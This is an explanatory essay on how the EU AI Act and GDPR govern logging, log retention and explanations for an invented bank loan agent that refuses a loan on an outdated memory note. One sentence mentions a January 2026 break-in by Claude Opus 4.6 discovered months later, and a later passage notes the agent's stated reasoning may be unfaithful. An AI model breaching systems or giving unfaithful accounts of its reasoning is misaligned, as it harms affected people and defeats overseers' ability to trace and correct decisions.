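Suppose a bank uses an agent to process loan applications. The agent gathers documents and recommends a decision, and a loan officer approves or rejects it. An applicant called Amira asks for €12,000, and this invented run follows:

| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent reads the application, in which Amira gives her income as €2,400 a month. |
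| 2 | It opens her bank statements, which confirm the income. |
| 3 | It retrieves a note from its memory: in 2024 Amira owed another lender €3,000. |
| 4 | It queries a credit register, which lists no open debts. |
| 5 | It writes that her existing debts leave no room for another loan. |
| 6 | It recommends refusal, and the loan officer refuses the loan. |

Amira has since repaid the €3,000, but nobody updated the note. Whether anyone discovers the error depends on what the log contains and who can read it.

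Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the company that sells the agent is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which gives both companies duties. These duties apply even if the agent only prepares a decision for a human. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and judging someone's finances from their personal data is profiling.

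### Recording, keeping and explaining the log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, events the provider needs to monitor its product after sale, and events the bank needs to monitor the agent in use. These purposes don't include explaining a decision to an applicant, so a log could comply with Article 12 and still be of little use to Amira.

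Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the bank each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks have to keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires, which can mean a longer period. Six months would not always be enough for an investigation, as Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 only in August.

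The words "under their control" matter for agents because several companies may hold records of a single run. The provider may rent its language model from another company, and a third company may operate the credit register. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If the agreement doesn't cover the model company's records, perhaps no company has a duty under Articles 19 and 26 to keep them.

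Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank instructions that describe what the agent can do, how accurate it is, where it is likely to fail and how people should oversee it. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. For this agent, useful instructions would explain whether the log includes retrieved notes and how a loan officer can find them. Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions, monitor how the agent works, tell applicants that it is being used and assign competent people to oversee it.

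### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that enforce the Act. For the loan agent, the dates are now:

| Duty | Where it is | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build in automatic logging | AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 |
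| Give the bank instructions | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the provider's logs | AI Act, Article 19 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the bank's logs, monitor the agent, inform applicants | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain an individual decision | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but the effect is uncertain |
| Give information about an automated decision | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | In force since 2018 |

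The original date for the first four was 2 August 2026. The deadline for high-risk systems that are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

Even in December 2027, the rules will not cover every loan agent. Under the amended Article 111, they apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market once its first unit is sold. If a provider sells its first copy in November 2027, a bank could buy an identical one in 2029 without either company taking on the new duties.

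This exception suits a machine better than an agent, whose provider may replace the language model or add tools several times a year. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, since it can alter every recommendation. It is less clear whether a new tool or a rewritten instruction would count, and the amended article gives no examples.

The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is the hardest to determine. Before the Omnibus, the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. Read literally, the amended Article 111 also exempts a bank whose agent is already on the market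 from the Act's duties in general, which would include the duty to explain. A bank that refuses a loan today could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86, and it would have a fairly good case based on the text.

Enforcement is also behind schedule. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum's review of the Omnibus, lists only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point for the Act (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose decisions were not final.

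### Does a retrieved note count as an event?

Article 12 lists the minimum a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit assessment or agents. The appliedAI Institute notes in its guide to record-keeping that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

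The Act therefore does not say whether the provider must keep Amira's bank statements, the query to the credit register or the note about her debt. The best argument for keeping the note is that Article 12 requires a log that helps to identify risks, and an agent that relies on outdated debts is a risk to every applicant. Without the note, the log would show a clean credit register and then a refusal for debt, and an investigator would have to guess why.

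But the article refers to events, and the provider could argue that this covers retrieving a note but not the note's wording. An entry such as "10:14, one note retrieved" would then be enough. That reading seems too narrow, because the entry would be the same for a correct note and an outdated one. Still, the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a court could accept less detail than an investigator would want.

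The Omnibus mentions agents once, in a new list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The codes show which systems each organisation is qualified to examine, and one covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The codes do not add to the logging duty.

### The standard on AI system logging

An international technical standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, could settle some of this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of that standard. Under the draft, the events a system must detect and log depend on risk. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so it would have to give a reason for leaving retrieved notes out of the log.

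According to the draft, the sources of information for the log "can include" communication between users and the system, communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. A tool call fits the second or third description, and the note about Amira fits the third. But in such standards, "can" marks a possibility, not a requirement as "shall" does, so this passage does not oblige anyone to log tool calls or memories.

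The log must also allow one event to be traced to another, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. For the loan agent, a link from the note to the recommendation would be easy to justify on the first two grounds. On feasibility, a program can record that the note was in the prompt, but not that the recommendation depended on it.

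The vote on this draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the standard had reached the final-draft stage and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was open for comments. The German standards body DIN lists the project as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the German version is also still a final draft. The European version is due to be published on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the logging duty begins.

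If the EU cites the European companion standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act. Until both are ready, a provider must work out what Article 12 requires, and a regulator may disagree with its interpretation.

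### What developers disclose

Until the duties apply, a bank choosing an agent depends on its contract and on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers looked for 45 kinds of information on each, such as how users can monitor the agent, when it asks for approval and how to stop it in an emergency. They used public sources and did not test the agents' behaviour.

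The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. By publication, 23% had responded, but only four of the 30 had made substantive comments.

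These figures cover safety in general, so they do not show how many agents keep a usable log. A developer may tell a paying customer more than it tells the public. But the figures suggest that a bank could not compare agents on safety from published documents alone, and that an applicant, who has no contract with the developer, would learn even less.

The index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as lending, but 13 of its 30 agents are business platforms on which a company can build its own agents. If the bank turned one of these general platforms into a loan assessor, Article 25 would treat the bank as the provider, so it would have to design the logging as well as keep the logs. The bank might also depend on another company for the model, since nearly all the agents in the index use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

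### What the bank must tell Amira

Amira's most useful right today comes from the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that seriously affects them. The bank might say that Amira's refusal was not automated because a loan officer signed it. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning would probably cover an agent's recommendation that loan officers almost always follow.

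In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what such information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked but did not get a proper answer. According to the Swiss legal site cdbf.ch, a Vienna court ruled that the customer should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values that went into it.

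The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the result. Disclosing the algorithm alone does not achieve this, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The law firm A&O Shearman points to paragraph 59 of the judgment, where the Court rejects a detailed description of every step for the same reason.

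Both parts of that paragraph apply to the loan agent. Its closest equivalent to a formula is the language model's billions of numerical weights, from which Amira would learn nothing. The raw log, which describes every step, might contain the note about her debt, but she would have to find that one line among pages of bank statements and tool results. She would also have no way of knowing that it had mattered more than the others.

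The Court suggests it would be better to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For an agent, the bank could find this out by replay. Suppose the agent recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 runs without it. The bank could then tell Amira that the agent used her income, her bank statements and a record of a €3,000 debt, and that without that record it would usually have recommended the loan. She could reply with proof that she had repaid the debt.

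It is hard to establish what a language model "actually applied". The bank's lending policy describes how the agent should assess people, which may differ from what it did. The reasoning in step 5 mentions debts, but it may be unfaithful, and a document that supports a refusal did not necessarily cause it. If the bank copied either into a letter without testing it, it could give Amira a clear but false explanation. But the Court said only that a comparison with different data could be appropriate. It was ruling on a credit-scoring company, and it did not say how a bank should establish what a language model relied on.

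### When a person makes the final decision

If the loan officer had studied the file and made an independent assessment, the GDPR right might not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies to decisions the bank made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects, and the applicant must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* then requires the bank to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

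The bank might tell Amira that an agent collected her documents and recommended refusal, and that the officer agreed because of her debts. That would cover the agent's role and the main element of the decision, but it wouldn't reveal that the information about the debt came from an old note. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers effectively challenge a decision. On that view, the bank would have to name the debt and say where the information came from. This reading is more sensible, since Amira can't correct an error she hasn't been told about.

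Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An analysis published by the research programme AlgoSoc therefore expects the GDPR to limit the article's practical effect. Article 86 may matter most for agents like this one, which leave the final decision to a person.

### Who can obtain what

The financial supervisor will usually enforce the AI Act against banks, while data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The table assumes that the new duties cover this agent:

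| | Now | From December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Its own logs, and whatever the bank agrees to share | The bank's warnings about risks and serious incidents as well |
| Bank | Whatever its contract provides | Instructions for using the agent and, where relevant, its logs |
| Regulator | Personal data and explanations, under the GDPR | Logs that the provider controls, on a reasoned request |
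| Amira | A copy of her personal data and, if the decision was automated, an explanation | Notice that the bank uses such a system, and an explanation under Article 86 where the GDPR gives none |

If an equality body suspects that the agent treats foreign applicants unfairly, the amended Article 77 lets it request documents through the supervisor, which must get them from the provider or the bank where necessary. This power covers documents that the Act requires someone to create or keep, and the logs the equality body would most need may not exist before December 2027.

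### Fuller logs, privacy and trade secrets

The AI Act gives Amira no right to the log itself. She can ask for a copy of her own data under the GDPR, but that right must not harm other people's rights, and the same log can contain their data and the companies' secrets. The more useful a log is to an investigator, the more of both it tends to hold:

| What the log keeps | What an investigator can do | What it exposes |
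| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and name of each tool call | See that the agent consulted its memory and the register | Very little |
| The values the agent extracted | Find the outdated debt | Amira's finances |
| Full prompts, notes and documents | Replay the run without the note | Other people's data, the provider's instructions and the bank's lending rules |

Amira's bank statements could show payments to a clinic, a donation to a political party and transfers from her partner, who never applied for a loan. The GDPR requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The Omnibus confirms that the GDPR still applies to data processed under the AI Act, so the logging duty does not justify copying every document into the log and keeping it indefinitely.

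The bank could store only the figures it used and a hash of each document. The hash would later show whether somebody had altered a document, but once the bank deletes the original, nobody can read it or use it to replay the run. A more practical compromise would be to keep the full record for a limited time in a separate, encrypted store and open it only for a complaint or an inspection. A break-in would still expose the data, which is a reason to leave out irrelevant documents from the start.

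If the log replaces "Amira" with "Applicant 17", nobody can replay it to test whether the agent treats applicants with certain names worse. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only when other data would not do, and they must delete the data afterwards. This does not entitle a bank to keep sensitive data in every log in case somebody complains.

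Under the *Dun and Bradstreet* judgment, a company that considers the requested information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment also bars national laws that, as a general rule, deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The bank therefore can't refuse a request just by calling its lending rules confidential.

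This protects an applicant who already disputes the explanation. Amira may never dispute it if the bank tells her only that her debts were too high. She might assume that the agent counted her credit card, and neither the authority nor the court would examine a note that nobody had told them about.
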